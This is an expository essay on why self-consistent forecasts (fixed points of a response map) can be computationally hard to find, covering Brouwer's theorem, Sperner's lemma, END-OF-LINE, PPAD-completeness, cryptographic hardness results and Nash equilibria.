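# The computational hardness of finding self-consistent forecasts

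## Forecasts that change what they predict

A self-consistent forecast still comes true after people have read it and acted on it. The idea matters when readers can influence the outcome, as they can with traffic but not with rain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a forecast's influence on its outcome performativity, and give examples in which it makes the forecast more or less likely to come true. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports a quiet route, drivers switch to that route until it is no longer quiet.

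In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such effects that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts used fixed-point arguments to show that accurate public predictions are possible in principle. These arguments do not show whether a forecaster can find such a prediction with a realistic amount of computing.

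*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of AI systems that make predictions, describes a model that forecasts stock prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If the model accounts for their trading, it may predict a decline that causes a sell-off and so comes true. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that fixed points are computationally difficult to find, but says the same problems arise when a model searches for the best approximation to one.

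### The response map and the bridge

Let x be a published forecast and f(x) the outcome that follows its publication. The function f, called the response map, covers everything that happens in between, including who reads the forecast, who believes it and what they do next. A forecast is self-consistent when f(x) = x, which makes x a fixed point of f. The distance between x and f(x) is the forecast's error, also called the gap.

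Suppose that a city publishes a forecast each morning of the share of drivers who will cross the river by a certain bridge, while the rest take a tunnel. Drivers dislike crowds, so a higher forecast for the bridge leads fewer of them to use it. Take as the response map

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(10(x − 0.4))).

If the city announces that the bridge will be empty, about 98% of drivers use it, since f(0) is about 0.98. If it announces that everyone will use the bridge, almost nobody does, since f(1) is about 0.002. Between these extremes f falls smoothly and equals the forecast at only one point, about 0.429, so if the city announces 42.9%, about 42.9% of drivers come.

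Traffic engineers face this problem in practice. Bottom's MIT doctoral thesis, *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance* (2000), builds the response map for a road network out of three maps. The first turns predicted traffic conditions into messages for drivers, the second turns the messages into route choices, and the third turns the route choices into traffic conditions. Guidance is consistent when the resulting conditions match the predicted ones.

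### Why re-forecasting can fail

One obvious way to find a consistent forecast is to work out the outcome of the current forecast, adopt that as the new forecast, and repeat. In the bridge example this fails even from a starting forecast of 0.43, which is little more than 0.001 from the consistent value. The outcome of that forecast is 0.426, and further rounds give 0.436, 0.410, 0.475, 0.320 and 0.690. By the tenth round the forecast is swinging between roughly 0.003 and 0.981, and it continues to do so forever. This happens because the slope of the curve at the consistent value is about −2.4, so each round turns a small error into one about 2.4 times as large on the opposite side.

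Ma and He (2024), in *Multi-class within-day dynamic traffic equilibrium with strategic travel time information*, give up on perfect traffic forecasts because, they argue, fully accounting for travellers' reactions would require endless re-forecasting. Their model stops after one step, giving some travellers current travel times and others a forecast that allows for reactions to those times. Bottom describes an earlier case in which the cycle appeared. A route guidance method by Kaufman and colleagues (1991) repeatedly computed the quickest routes and simulated the traffic that would result if guided drivers followed them. When it used the simulator's travel times directly, the method always ended up cycling, and the researchers had to add a heuristic to make it converge.

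The city can avoid an endless regress by moving its forecast only halfway towards the predicted outcome in each round. The distance to the consistent forecast then shrinks by at least a quarter each time, so the forecasts converge. Bottom tested a related approach, the method of successive averages, which gives each new outcome less weight than the one before. It found fixed points in all the noisy traffic problems he tried. However, he deliberately used a simple simulator, and success there does not guarantee success with other response maps.

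### Ten halvings

A much more reliable method exists for single-number forecasts. Suppose the city can test forecasts on a simulation of its drivers before publishing one. In each test, called a query, the city submits a forecast and observes the outcome it would produce. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, a consistent forecast lies above the one tested, and if it is lower, one lies below. The city can therefore discard half of the remaining interval by testing its midpoint.

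| Query | Trial forecast | Outcome | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.818 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.562 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.407 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0.484 | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |

After ten queries the interval runs from about 0.4287 to 0.4297 and is 1/1024 wide. The forecast error this width allows depends on how sharply drivers react. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the outcome can move per unit of change in the forecast. For the bridge L is 2.5, because the curve is steepest at x = 0.4, where raising the forecast by one percentage point lowers the share of drivers by about 2.5 points. If x is any forecast in the final interval and x* is the consistent one, they differ by at most 1/1024, so their outcomes differ by at most 2.5/1024. Since the outcome of x* is x* itself, the gap between x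 and its outcome is at most (1 + 2.5)/1024, or about 0.0034. The city can therefore publish any number in the interval and miss by at most about a third of a percentage point.

### Why a consistent forecast exists

The halving method requires the response map to be continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. A share lies between 0 and 1, so the outcome cannot be below the forecast at x = 0 or above it at x = 1. Because the map is continuous, the outcome must equal the forecast at some x from 0 to 1.

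A self-consistent forecast may not exist if drivers' response to the forecast is discontinuous. Suppose every driver takes the bridge if the forecast is at most 0.4 and the tunnel otherwise. Then any forecast up to 0.4 fills the bridge, any higher forecast empties it, and no forecast comes true. The curve in the example is smooth because drivers differ in how much crowding they will tolerate. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (2018) considers this difficulty in forecasting the behavior of a large group. It notes that members of a completely homogeneous population all respond to the same input in the same way, but proves that a self-fulfilling forecasting policy exists in its model of a large population.

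The number of drivers must also be whole, so the real share changes in small jumps. With 1,000 drivers, if the outcome is f(x) rounded to the nearest driver, the forecast x* is off by at most 0.0005. This is one reason to settle for approximate consistency, which can mean several things.

The general result behind these arguments is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from the early twentieth century. By this theorem, a continuous map of a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. A closed set includes its boundary, a bounded set does not stretch to infinity, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The range from 0 to 1 meets all three conditions. A ring is not convex, and rotating it slightly moves every point, so that map has no fixed point.

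The conditions can also fail in economic applications. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg, looking back in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), claimed only that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions "conceptually at least one correct prediction exists".

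Even where Brouwer's theorem applies, it doesn't show how to find a fixed point. A standard proof shows only that having no fixed point would lead to a contradiction. If a continuous map of a disc into itself had no fixed point, one could use it to pull the whole disc onto its rim without tearing it or moving the rim, which is impossible. The same problem arises in game theory. In 1951 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, a choice of possibly random strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) points out that his proof relies on Brouwer's theorem and so left open whether an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria exists.

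### Forecasts of many linked quantities

Most interesting forecasts contain more than one number, and the dimension of a forecast, d, is how many it contains. A city that forecasts hourly traffic on each of its ten bridges for a day publishes a forecast of dimension 240. These quantities depend on one another, because a driver who avoids one bridge at eight o'clock may take another, or leave at seven. Similarly, travellers who receive forecasts in Ma and He's model see predicted travel times for each path at a series of departure times.

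Brouwer's theorem also applies to forecasts of several quantities, but the halving method no longer works. Suppose the city forecasts the traffic on two bridges, and a query shows that its figure for the first was too high. With one bridge, this would rule out every higher figure. With two, the consistent forecast may still have a higher figure for the first bridge if its figure for the second is also different. The query rules out only a small neighbourhood around the trial forecast because, by the earlier reasoning about the gap, no consistent forecast can lie closer to the trial than the trial's gap divided by 1 + L. Covering the whole space with such neighbourhoods quickly becomes impractical as the number of bridges grows. A grid of 100 possible values for each of ten bridges already contains 10^20 combinations, though this does not settle whether every search must be nearly this slow.

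### What the forecaster knows about the response map

The difficulty of the search depends on how the forecaster can access f. In the black-box setting, the forecaster can query f but cannot see how it works, and the natural measure of difficulty is the number of queries. The simulation in the bridge example is a black box, and Bottom treats the component maps of his traffic model "essentially as 'black boxes'". He also found that methods relying on the map's Lipschitz properties have no rigorous guarantee in route guidance, because those properties are usually unknown.

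In the other setting, the forecaster has f as an explicit circuit, a complete list of the elementary operations that turn a forecast into an outcome. The forecaster can still run f on any forecast, but can also use the circuit's structure. For the bridge, the formula gives an outcome of 0.5 and a slope of −2.5 at x = 0.4. Extending a straight line with that slope from this point to the line of equality gives a forecast of about 0.4286, whose gap is only about 0.0005. Using the formula at this one point thus gives a smaller gap than ten queries guarantee. A lower bound on the number of queries therefore does not settle how hard the problem is for someone who can read the circuit, and showing hardness in that setting needs a different kind of evidence.

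Both settings assume that the forecaster has the correct response map. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) stresses that the forecaster must know every relationship in the model, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and so may never learn the correct prediction even if it exists. In the bridge example, if half the drivers ignore the forecast and split evenly between bridge and tunnel, the consistent forecast moves from 0.429 to about 0.445. Better data could supply the missing information, but the computational obstacle would remain even for a forecaster who knew the response map perfectly.

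Computer scientists usually make that obstacle precise by asking whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. In the circuit setting, the input is the circuit and the required accuracy, written out in digits. For a single number, the halving method meets this standard, since ten more halvings make the interval about a thousand times narrower. Checking every point on a grid does not, because the same gain in accuracy requires about a thousand times as many points.

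Nobody has proved that finding consistent forecasts in many dimensions takes more than polynomial time. The evidence that it does comes from reductions, which translate one problem into another so that an efficient method for the second would also solve the first. For example, a general method for finding where a function equals zero can find a consistent forecast when applied to f(x) − x. So if consistent forecasts are hard to find, zeros of functions are hard to find too. Showing that forecasting itself is hard requires a reduction to a forecasting problem from problems that researchers already believe to be hard. The relevant ones belong to a class called PPAD. Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that problems in this class always have a solution because of a specific combinatorial principle.

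## Why a consistent forecast can exist and still be hard to find

PPAD is based on the principle that if every node of a finite directed graph has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow, then a path that has a start must also have an end. This fact is enough to prove Brouwer's theorem, and the proof shows how a consistent forecast can be certain to exist even though the obvious search for it takes an impractical number of steps.

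### Sperner's lemma

Suppose a large triangle has one red, one green and one blue corner, and rows of points joined to their neighbours divide it into small triangles. Each remaining point on a side of the large triangle has the colour of one of that side's two corners, and points in the interior can have any colour. By Sperner's lemma, which Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, at least one small triangle has corners of all three colours.

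The following colouring has four rows of points:

```
         R
       G   R
     R   G   B
   G   G   B   B
```

Joining neighbouring points gives nine small triangles. Only one has all three colours, and its corners are the second point of the second row and the last two points of the third row.

In the proof of the lemma, each small triangle is a room and each edge between a red and a green point is a door. A room with one red, one green and one blue corner has exactly one door. A room with red and green corners but no blue one has two doors, and every other room has none. Someone who enters a room through a door therefore finds either all three colours or exactly one other door to leave by.

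In the example, the left side has three doors from outside because the colours down it are red, green, red, green. A visitor who enters by the top door walks through the top triangle and the upside-down triangle below it, then arrives in the three-coloured triangle. A visitor who enters by the middle door walks through three triangles and leaves by the bottom door.

The general proof relies on the number of outside doors being odd. They all lie on the red–green side, since the red–blue side has no green points and the green–blue side has no red ones. The colours along the red–green side start with red and end with green, so they change an odd number of times, and each change is an outside door. A visitor can't return to a room, because the first room visited twice would need a third door. Since there are finitely many rooms, each visit ends either in a three-coloured room or back outside.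 Each visit that ends outside uses two outside doors, so at least one door is left over, and the visit that starts there ends in a three-coloured room.

### From colours to forecasts

Suppose the city adds a ferry and forecasts the shares of drivers who will take the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry. The three shares add up to 1, so any two determine the third, and every possible forecast is a point in a triangle. At the top corner everyone takes the bridge, at the bottom left everyone takes the tunnel, and at the bottom right everyone takes the ferry. The response map f takes each point in the triangle to a point in the same triangle.

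The city now lays a grid over the triangle, with steps of 1/n in each share, and colours each grid point x by the direction of f(x) − x. Red stands for the bridge, green for the tunnel and blue for the ferry. Each point gets the colour of a route that has a positive share in the forecast and no larger a share in the outcome. For example, if the forecast is 50% for the bridge, 30% for the tunnel and 20% for the ferry, and the outcome would be 40%, 35% and 25%, the point is red because only the bridge's share does not grow. If several routes qualify, the city can choose any of them. At least one always does, because if every route with a positive share in the forecast had a larger share in the outcome, the outcome shares would add up to more than 1.

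This colouring obeys Sperner's rule. At the top corner only the bridge has a positive forecast, so the corner is red. Along the left side the ferry's forecast is zero, so no point there is blue, and the same kind of reasoning applies to the other corners and sides. The lemma therefore guarantees a small triangle whose corners have all three colours.

Every forecast in that small triangle is nearly consistent. The distance between two forecasts, or two outcomes, is the largest difference in any one share. Any forecast x in the triangle is within 1/n of the red corner, so its outcome is within L/n of the red corner's outcome. The bridge gains nothing at the red corner, so it gains at most (1 + L)/n at x. The green and blue corners give the same limit for the tunnel and the ferry. The three changes add up to zero, so no route can lose more than 2(1 + L)/n, and the gap between x and its outcome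 is at most that large. With L = 2.5 and n = 1,024, the forecast misses by at most 0.7 percentage points.

As the grid gets finer, these forecasts cluster around at least one point of the triangle, and because f is continuous, that point is an exact fixed point. This proves Brouwer's theorem for the triangle. The same argument with d + 1 colours works for a forecast with d free numbers.

The proof also gives a search method, since the city can walk through the doors until it reaches a three-coloured triangle. However, a grid with n = 1,024 contains more than a million small triangles, and the walk may pass through a large fraction of them. Each additional binary digit of accuracy quadruples the number of triangles, whereas halving needs only one more query per digit.

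### The END-OF-LINE problem

Each route through the rooms has a direction if we always go through doors with the red point on our left. Anyone standing in a room can then work out which room comes next and which came before, without knowing how they got there.

Adding one point also leaves only one outside door. The extra point is green, lies to the left of the triangle and is joined to every point on the left side. The new triangles have no blue corners, so none of them has all three colours. The remaining outside door is the edge between the extra point and the top corner, so the search starts there. In the example, the route that went in by one door and out by another becomes a closed loop, which a path from the remaining door never reaches.

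Removing the geometry leaves a problem about graphs, called END-OF-LINE. The nodes are the 2^n strings of n bits. For each node, the successor circuit S outputs a candidate next node, and the predecessor circuit P outputs a candidate previous one. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) defines the graph to have an arrow from u to a different node v when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Because an arrow requires both conditions, each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, whatever the circuits compute. The string of all zeros has an arrow out and none in, so it starts a path.

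The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. One always exists, because the path from the all-zeros string must end somewhere. Goldberg calls the problem END OF THE LINE but grants that END-OF-LINE is arguably the better name, because the graph may contain many lines and the problem doesn't ask for the end of any particular one.

Following the path from its start always works, but it can take exponentially many steps. With strings of only 100 bits, the graph has about 1.3 × 10^30 nodes. A computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all, even though the two circuits might fit on a page.

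A hard instance needs a long path, and its circuits must order the nodes so that there is no visible shortcut to the end. For example, if S adds 1 to each string, read as a binary number, until it reaches the largest, and P subtracts 1, the path visits every node, but anyone who reads the circuits can see that it ends at the string of all ones.

### TFNP, PPAD and Brouwer

END-OF-LINE belongs to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Factoring is a familiar example. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, and multiplying the factors confirms it, but no published method finds the factors in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

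Researchers classify TFNP problems by the principle that guarantees a solution. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs", as the class of problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE. For each such problem, one polynomial-time algorithm turns any instance into a pair of circuits that form an END-OF-LINE instance, and another turns any solution of that instance into a solution of the original problem. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it.

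To place forecasting in this scheme, computer scientists ask for an approximate fixed point, because an exact one may be an irrational number that no computer can write out in full. The input is a circuit for f, a Lipschitz constant L and a tolerance ε, and the task is to find an ε-fixed point, a forecast whose gap is at most ε. Since the circuit may compute a function that violates L, two forecasts whose outcomes differ by more than L allows also count as a solution, which guarantees that every input has one.

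This problem, known as BROUWER, is PPAD-complete. It is in PPAD because, as described above, Sperner's colouring turns the response map into rooms and doors, and the circuits for S and P only need to find the doors of one room at a time.

The other half of the claim requires translating END-OF-LINE into BROUWER, by building a response map that encodes the graph inside a cube. Each node gets its own small region, and a thin tube connects two regions when an arrow joins their nodes. Inside a tube, the outcome lies a little further along the tube than the forecast. Outside the tubes, the outcome always differs from the forecast in one default direction. The construction blends these differences so that they cancel only where a tube ends. The tube for the known start begins at the boundary of the cube, where it creates no solution. Anyone who finds an ε-fixed point, for a small enough ε, has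 therefore found the end of a path.

Papadimitriou proved PPAD-completeness for three dimensions in 1994. The proof is harder in two dimensions because tubes in a flat square sometimes have to cross. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that two-dimensional Sperner, the problem of finding a three-coloured triangle, is also PPAD-complete when a circuit computes the colours. At each crossing, they reconnected the two tubes so that they turn away from each other. This changes which start leads to which end, but it creates no new ends, and any end solves END-OF-LINE.

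Repeated halving efficiently finds a consistent forecast of one number, but a forecast with only two free numbers can be as hard to find as the solution to any problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium. This result concerns the worst case over all response maps that a circuit can compute. It assumes that the tolerance is written out in digits, so each extra digit makes the grid ten times finer. A much coarser tolerance can make the problem easier.

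### Why NP-completeness does not fit

The usual evidence that a problem is hard is NP-completeness. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time. Whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes is such a question, because a timetable without clashes is the proof. The question is also NP-complete, so an efficient method for answering it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

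A consistent forecast always exists for a continuous response map on a suitable set, so deciding whether one exists isn't hard. In 1991 Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave a simple argument that finding one is unlikely to be as hard as timetabling.

Suppose someone could turn every timetabling problem into a response map, and translate any consistent forecast for that map back into either a timetable without clashes or the answer that none exists. If a school has no such timetable, its response map still has a consistent forecast, x. Anyone could check that x is consistent and translate it back to learn that the school has no timetable, so x would be a short proof of this. Since timetabling is NP-complete, every "no" answer to a question in NP would then have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs.

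Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. A valid timetable is easy to exhibit, but there is no evident reason why every impossible case should have a short proof. The argument applies to every problem in TFNP, since it uses only the facts that a solution always exists and that checking it is easy. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out, P ≠ NP therefore can't serve as the basis for the hardness of TFNP unless NP = coNP. (P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have polynomial-time algorithms.)

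The problem can become NP-complete again when a solution is not guaranteed to exist. For example, a game always has at least one Nash equilibrium, but deciding whether it has a second is NP-complete.

### How strong the evidence is

The claim that consistent forecasts are hard to find is a conjecture, and will probably remain one for a long time, because proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every problem in TFNP, and so every problem in PPAD, would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

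One reason to think PPAD-complete problems are hard is that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them since 1994, although researchers in economics, game theory and topology have approached them in different ways. A polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield one for all the others. Goldberg adds that END-OF-LINE allows arbitrary circuits, which seem hard to analyse in polynomial time. Neither reason rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that nobody has thought of yet.

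A forecaster who can only query the response map provably needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension. The proofs rely on no unproven assumptions, but hardness in this black-box setting does not necessarily carry over to a solver who can see the map's code, as Fleming, Göös and colleagues point out in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026).

Cryptography provides evidence about circuits. The basic tool here is a long computation that starts from a known value and repeatedly applies the same step. It comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a given value is the one at step i. If nobody can skip ahead, finding the last value takes as long as the computation itself. Cryptographers call this the sink-of-verifiable-line problem.

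Turning such a computation into END-OF-LINE requires a predecessor circuit, but most computations are easy to run forwards and hard to run backwards. Storing a few intermediate values solves this. Suppose a computer has room for two values. It computes the value at step 1 and uses it to compute the value at step 2. It then erases the value at step 1 and uses the free space for the value at step 3. Each of these four moves is reversible, because the computer can recompute the erased value from the start. In general, room for j values is enough to reach step 2^j − 1, in (3^j − 1)/2 moves, so about 20 stored values are enough for a million steps. Each node of the END-OF-LINE graph lists the values in storage at one moment, and the verifier excludes lists with false values.

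### Which assumptions the cryptographic results need

The strength of this evidence depends on what a proof assumes. A problem is polynomially hard if no polynomial-time attack solves it, and subexponentially hard if, for some constant c above 0, no attack running in time 2^(n^c) solves it. Subexponential hardness is a stronger assumption, so it is more likely to be false. Quasi-polynomial hardness lies between the two.

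Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen constructed the first hard instances of PPAD from cryptography in 2015. Their successor program contains a secret key. Given a number i with a valid signature, it outputs i + 1 with a valid signature for i + 1, so the only way to get the last number's signature seems to be to go through all the others. To hide the key, they assumed quasi-polynomially secure indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. They also assumed subexponentially hard injective one-way functions, which are easy to compute, hard to invert and never give the same output for two inputs. Obfuscation is one of the strongest assumptions in cryptography, so on its own this result was limited evidence that PPAD is hard.

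Later work has replaced obfuscation with more familiar assumptions. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues survey this work in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026). In 2019 Arka Rai Choudhuri and colleagues built a line out of #SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. Each stage of the count carries a short proof that the count is correct so far. These proofs start out interactive, with a verifier asking random questions. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction by computing the questions with a hash function, a program that scrambles its input in a fixed way. The result therefore depends on #SAT being hard and on the hash function being safe for this purpose.

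The safety of the hash function was the weak point. Jawale and Khurana (2020), in *Lossy Correlation Intractability and PPAD Hardness from Sub-exponential LWE*, constructed a suitable one from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving systems of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Many encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on LWE being hard. If LWE is subexponentially hard, a fast algorithm for END-OF-LINE would yield one for #SAT. In 2021 Jawale and Khurana, with Yael Tauman Kalai and Rachel Zhang, also derived hard random instances of PPAD problems from the same assumption.

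This result is compatible with Megiddo and Papadimitriou's, even though counting a formula's solutions also reveals whether it has any. Some ends in the new graph correspond to false proofs that pass verification. If the hash function is secure, no efficient algorithm can find these ends, so an efficient algorithm for END-OF-LINE would return the true count. But because they exist, an end offered as proof that a formula has no solutions could correspond to a false proof, so NP need not equal coNP.

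Other results need only polynomial hardness of LWE, but they add a second assumption. Bitansky and colleagues (2022) added the difficulty of iterated squaring, which is repeatedly squaring a number in a mathematical group of unknown size, apparently with no shortcut. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) instead adds an assumption about how hard polynomial-time computations with limited memory are on average.

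In 2026 Choudhuri derived PPAD-hardness from the short integer solution problem (SIS), without needing public-key encryption. In SIS, the solver receives a random matrix A and must find a short nonzero integer vector z such that Az = 0 modulo a number q. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that cryptographers trust SIS because Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving random instances is at least as hard as approximating certain geometric problems on their worst instances. Batziou and colleagues note two qualifications to Choudhuri's result. It allows z to be much longer than usual, which makes SIS easier to solve, so the result needs a stronger assumption about its hardness. It also requires a second search problem, for which even algorithms of exponential size almost never find a solution.

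The existence of one-way functions is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. According to Fleming and colleagues, nobody has derived the hardness of PPAD, or of any other standard subclass of TFNP, from that assumption alone. Their result comes close to doing so in an idealised setting, the random oracle model, where everyone can query the same perfectly random function. They prove that PPAD is hard on average in this model, meaning that an efficient procedure generates instances that any solver making polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of solving. The proof needs no unproven assumption within the model, but real programs must replace the random function with a hash function whose code the solver can read. Whether a similar result holds under standard assumptions is open. The work is a recent preprint. ChatGPT 6 found the proof for PPAD after Fleming and colleagues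 gave it two of their other results, and they then simplified the proof.

Batziou and colleagues note that the earlier cryptographic results all carry over to UEOPL, a subclass of PPAD designed to capture problems with a single solution. Its graphs should contain only one line, and each node on that line should have a higher number than the one before. A consistent forecast may therefore be hard to find even if we know that it is the only one and can measure progress towards it.

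Batziou and colleagues also consider response maps in which forecasts reinforce outcomes. Suppose that several banks are at risk of a run, and that a higher forecast of withdrawals at any bank never reduces withdrawals at any of them. If the forecasts lie on a grid of whole numbers, Tarski's 1955 theorem guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, even if depositors react abruptly. Batziou and colleagues show that finding one from the circuit takes more than polynomial time if any of several cryptographic assumptions holds, for instance polynomially hard LWE together with iterated squaring. Their strongest lower bounds are quasi-polynomial, meaning the input length raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of that length. This is far below exponential time but still too slow to count as efficient.

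## Forecasting players who read the forecast

The hard response maps of the previous section come from arbitrary circuits, and it isn't obvious that any group of people would respond to a forecast that way. Games are a more natural source of response maps, because the payoffs determine how players respond. A public forecast of how players will act is self-consistent exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, and finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as END-OF-LINE, even in two-player games.

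### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Row and Column each choose Heads or Tails at the same time. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

Suppose an analyst whom both players trust announces that Row will play Heads with probability 0.6. Column would win with probability 0.6 by playing Tails and only 0.4 by playing Heads, so Column plays Tails. Row anticipates this and also plays Tails, so the forecast fails.

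Any forecast above one half for Row fails in the same way. If the forecast is below one half, Column always plays Heads, so Row does too, and the forecast fails again. The forecast for Row must therefore be one half, and similar reasoning shows the same for Column. Each player then wins half the time whatever they do, so neither gains by departing from the forecast.

Because the players are indifferent, the forecast can still be correct after they read it, but their payoffs give them no reason to toss a fair coin. Row could play Heads every time and lose nothing, as long as Column still believed the forecast. A forecast of a game therefore leads to a set of possible outcomes, and it is self-consistent if it is in that set.

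A forecast of a game gives a probability for each strategy of each player, and assumes that the players randomise independently. A player who believes the forecast calculates the expected payoff of each strategy if the others play as forecast, and uses only the strategies with the highest payoff. The forecast can come true if and only if every strategy it gives a positive probability is one of these.

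Daskalakis and colleagues give this condition as an equivalent definition of a Nash equilibrium. If a forecast is self-consistent, no player can gain by deviating alone. Conversely, if a forecast is a Nash equilibrium, players who read it have no reason to deviate from it.

### From games to fixed points

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly to players who always choose their best strategy. In matching pennies, Column's best choice jumps from Heads to Tails as the forecast probability that Row plays Heads rises past one half. Nash avoided such jumps with a continuous map that moves each player only part of the way towards better strategies.

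Given a forecast, let the gain of a strategy be the amount by which it would beat the player's forecast mix, or zero if it would not beat it. Nash's map changes the probability of each strategy as follows:

new probability = (old probability + gain) / (1 + sum of the player's gains).

Suppose the forecast is that Row plays Heads with probability 0.6 and Column with probability 0.5. Column would get 0.4 from Heads, 0.6 from Tails and 0.5 from the forecast mix, so switching to Tails gains 0.1 and switching to Heads gains nothing. Nash's map lowers Column's probability of Heads to 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455. Row is indifferent, so Row's probability stays at 0.6.

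The fixed points of this map are exactly the Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, no strategy beats the player's mix, so all the gains are zero and the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the map changes nothing. Each player's mix includes at least one strategy that does no better than the mix, because the payoff of a mix is an average over its strategies. That strategy has no gain, so its probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1. All the player's gains are therefore zero, so no deviation helps.

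Nash's map is useful because its fixed points are the Nash equilibria and it is easy to compute, but its gap does not measure how wrong a forecast would be if the players read it. In the example the gap is only about 0.045, but a Column who believed the forecast would play Tails for certain, so the forecast of 0.5 would be off by 0.5.

Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + 2Urn(n + 1) for a game with r players, n strategies each and payoffs between 0 and U. This bound is 25 for matching pennies. They show that no player can gain much by deviating when the gap is small enough. A walk through a grid, like the one for the triangle of forecasts, therefore leads to an approximate equilibrium, which places the problem in PPAD.

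### Players who do arithmetic

It is much more difficult to prove that finding equilibria is as hard as any problem in PPAD. The proof has to turn every response map from a PPAD-complete version of BROUWER into a game whose equilibria reveal the map's fixed points. Daskalakis and colleagues do this with a game whose players compute the map.

Each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number. Copying a number requires three players, called Alice, the copier and the checker. Alice plays 1 with probability a. The checker receives a payoff of 1 for playing 1 if the copier also plays 1, or for playing 0 if Alice plays 1. The copier receives a payoff of 1 for choosing a different strategy from the checker.

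In equilibrium the copier must play 1 with probability a. If the copier played 1 more often than Alice, the checker would always play 1, so the copier would always play 0, a contradiction. If the copier played 1 less often than Alice, the checker would always play 0, so the copier would always play 1, again a contradiction. The copier and the checker are in effect playing matching pennies, with Alice's probability replacing one half as the balancing point.

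Other operations only require changing the checker's payoff for playing 0. Bob is another input player, who plays 1 with probability b, and the copier becomes the output player.

| Operation | Checker's payoff for playing 0 | Output player's probability of playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 if Alice plays 1 | a |
| Multiply by a constant c | c if Alice plays 1 | ca, or 1 if ca is larger than 1 |
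| Add | 1 for each of Alice and Bob who plays 1 | a + b, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1 |
| Subtract | 1 if Alice plays 1, less 1 if Bob plays 1 | a − b, or 0 if the difference is negative |
| Multiply | 1 if Alice and Bob both play 1 | ab |

These small groups are called gadgets. The output player of one gadget can be an input player of the next, so a large enough game can carry out a long calculation. If the players are only in approximate equilibrium, each gadget adds a small error.

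### Ties and averaging

One more player is enough to compare a, the probability that Alice plays 1, with b, the probability that Bob plays 1. This player gets a payoff of 1 for playing 0 if Alice plays 1, and for playing 1 if Bob plays 1. The player therefore chooses 1 if a is less than b and 0 if a is greater than b. If a and b are equal, the player is indifferent and can play 1 with any probability.

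A better design cannot remove this defect. Suppose a comparison gadget always gave 0 when a and b were equal, b were 1, and Alice copied the gadget's output. If a were 1, the gadget would give 0, and Alice would have to play 0. If a were less than 1, the gadget would give 1, and Alice would have to play 1. The game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. This game resembles the earlier example in which all drivers abandon the bridge at the same threshold.

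The defect matters because the game has to simulate a circuit that works with binary digits. Three players represent the coordinates of a forecast, which is a point in a cube, and other players extract the binary digits of each coordinate by repeated comparison and subtraction. For example, 0.6 is at least 1/2, so its first digit is 1 and 0.1 remains. The remainder is less than 1/4 and 1/8 but more than 1/16, so the next three digits are 0, 0 and 1.

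If a coordinate lies very close to one of these thresholds, some of its "digits" may be neither 0 nor 1. The circuit's output is then meaningless, and the game could have an equilibrium that does not correspond to any fixed point.

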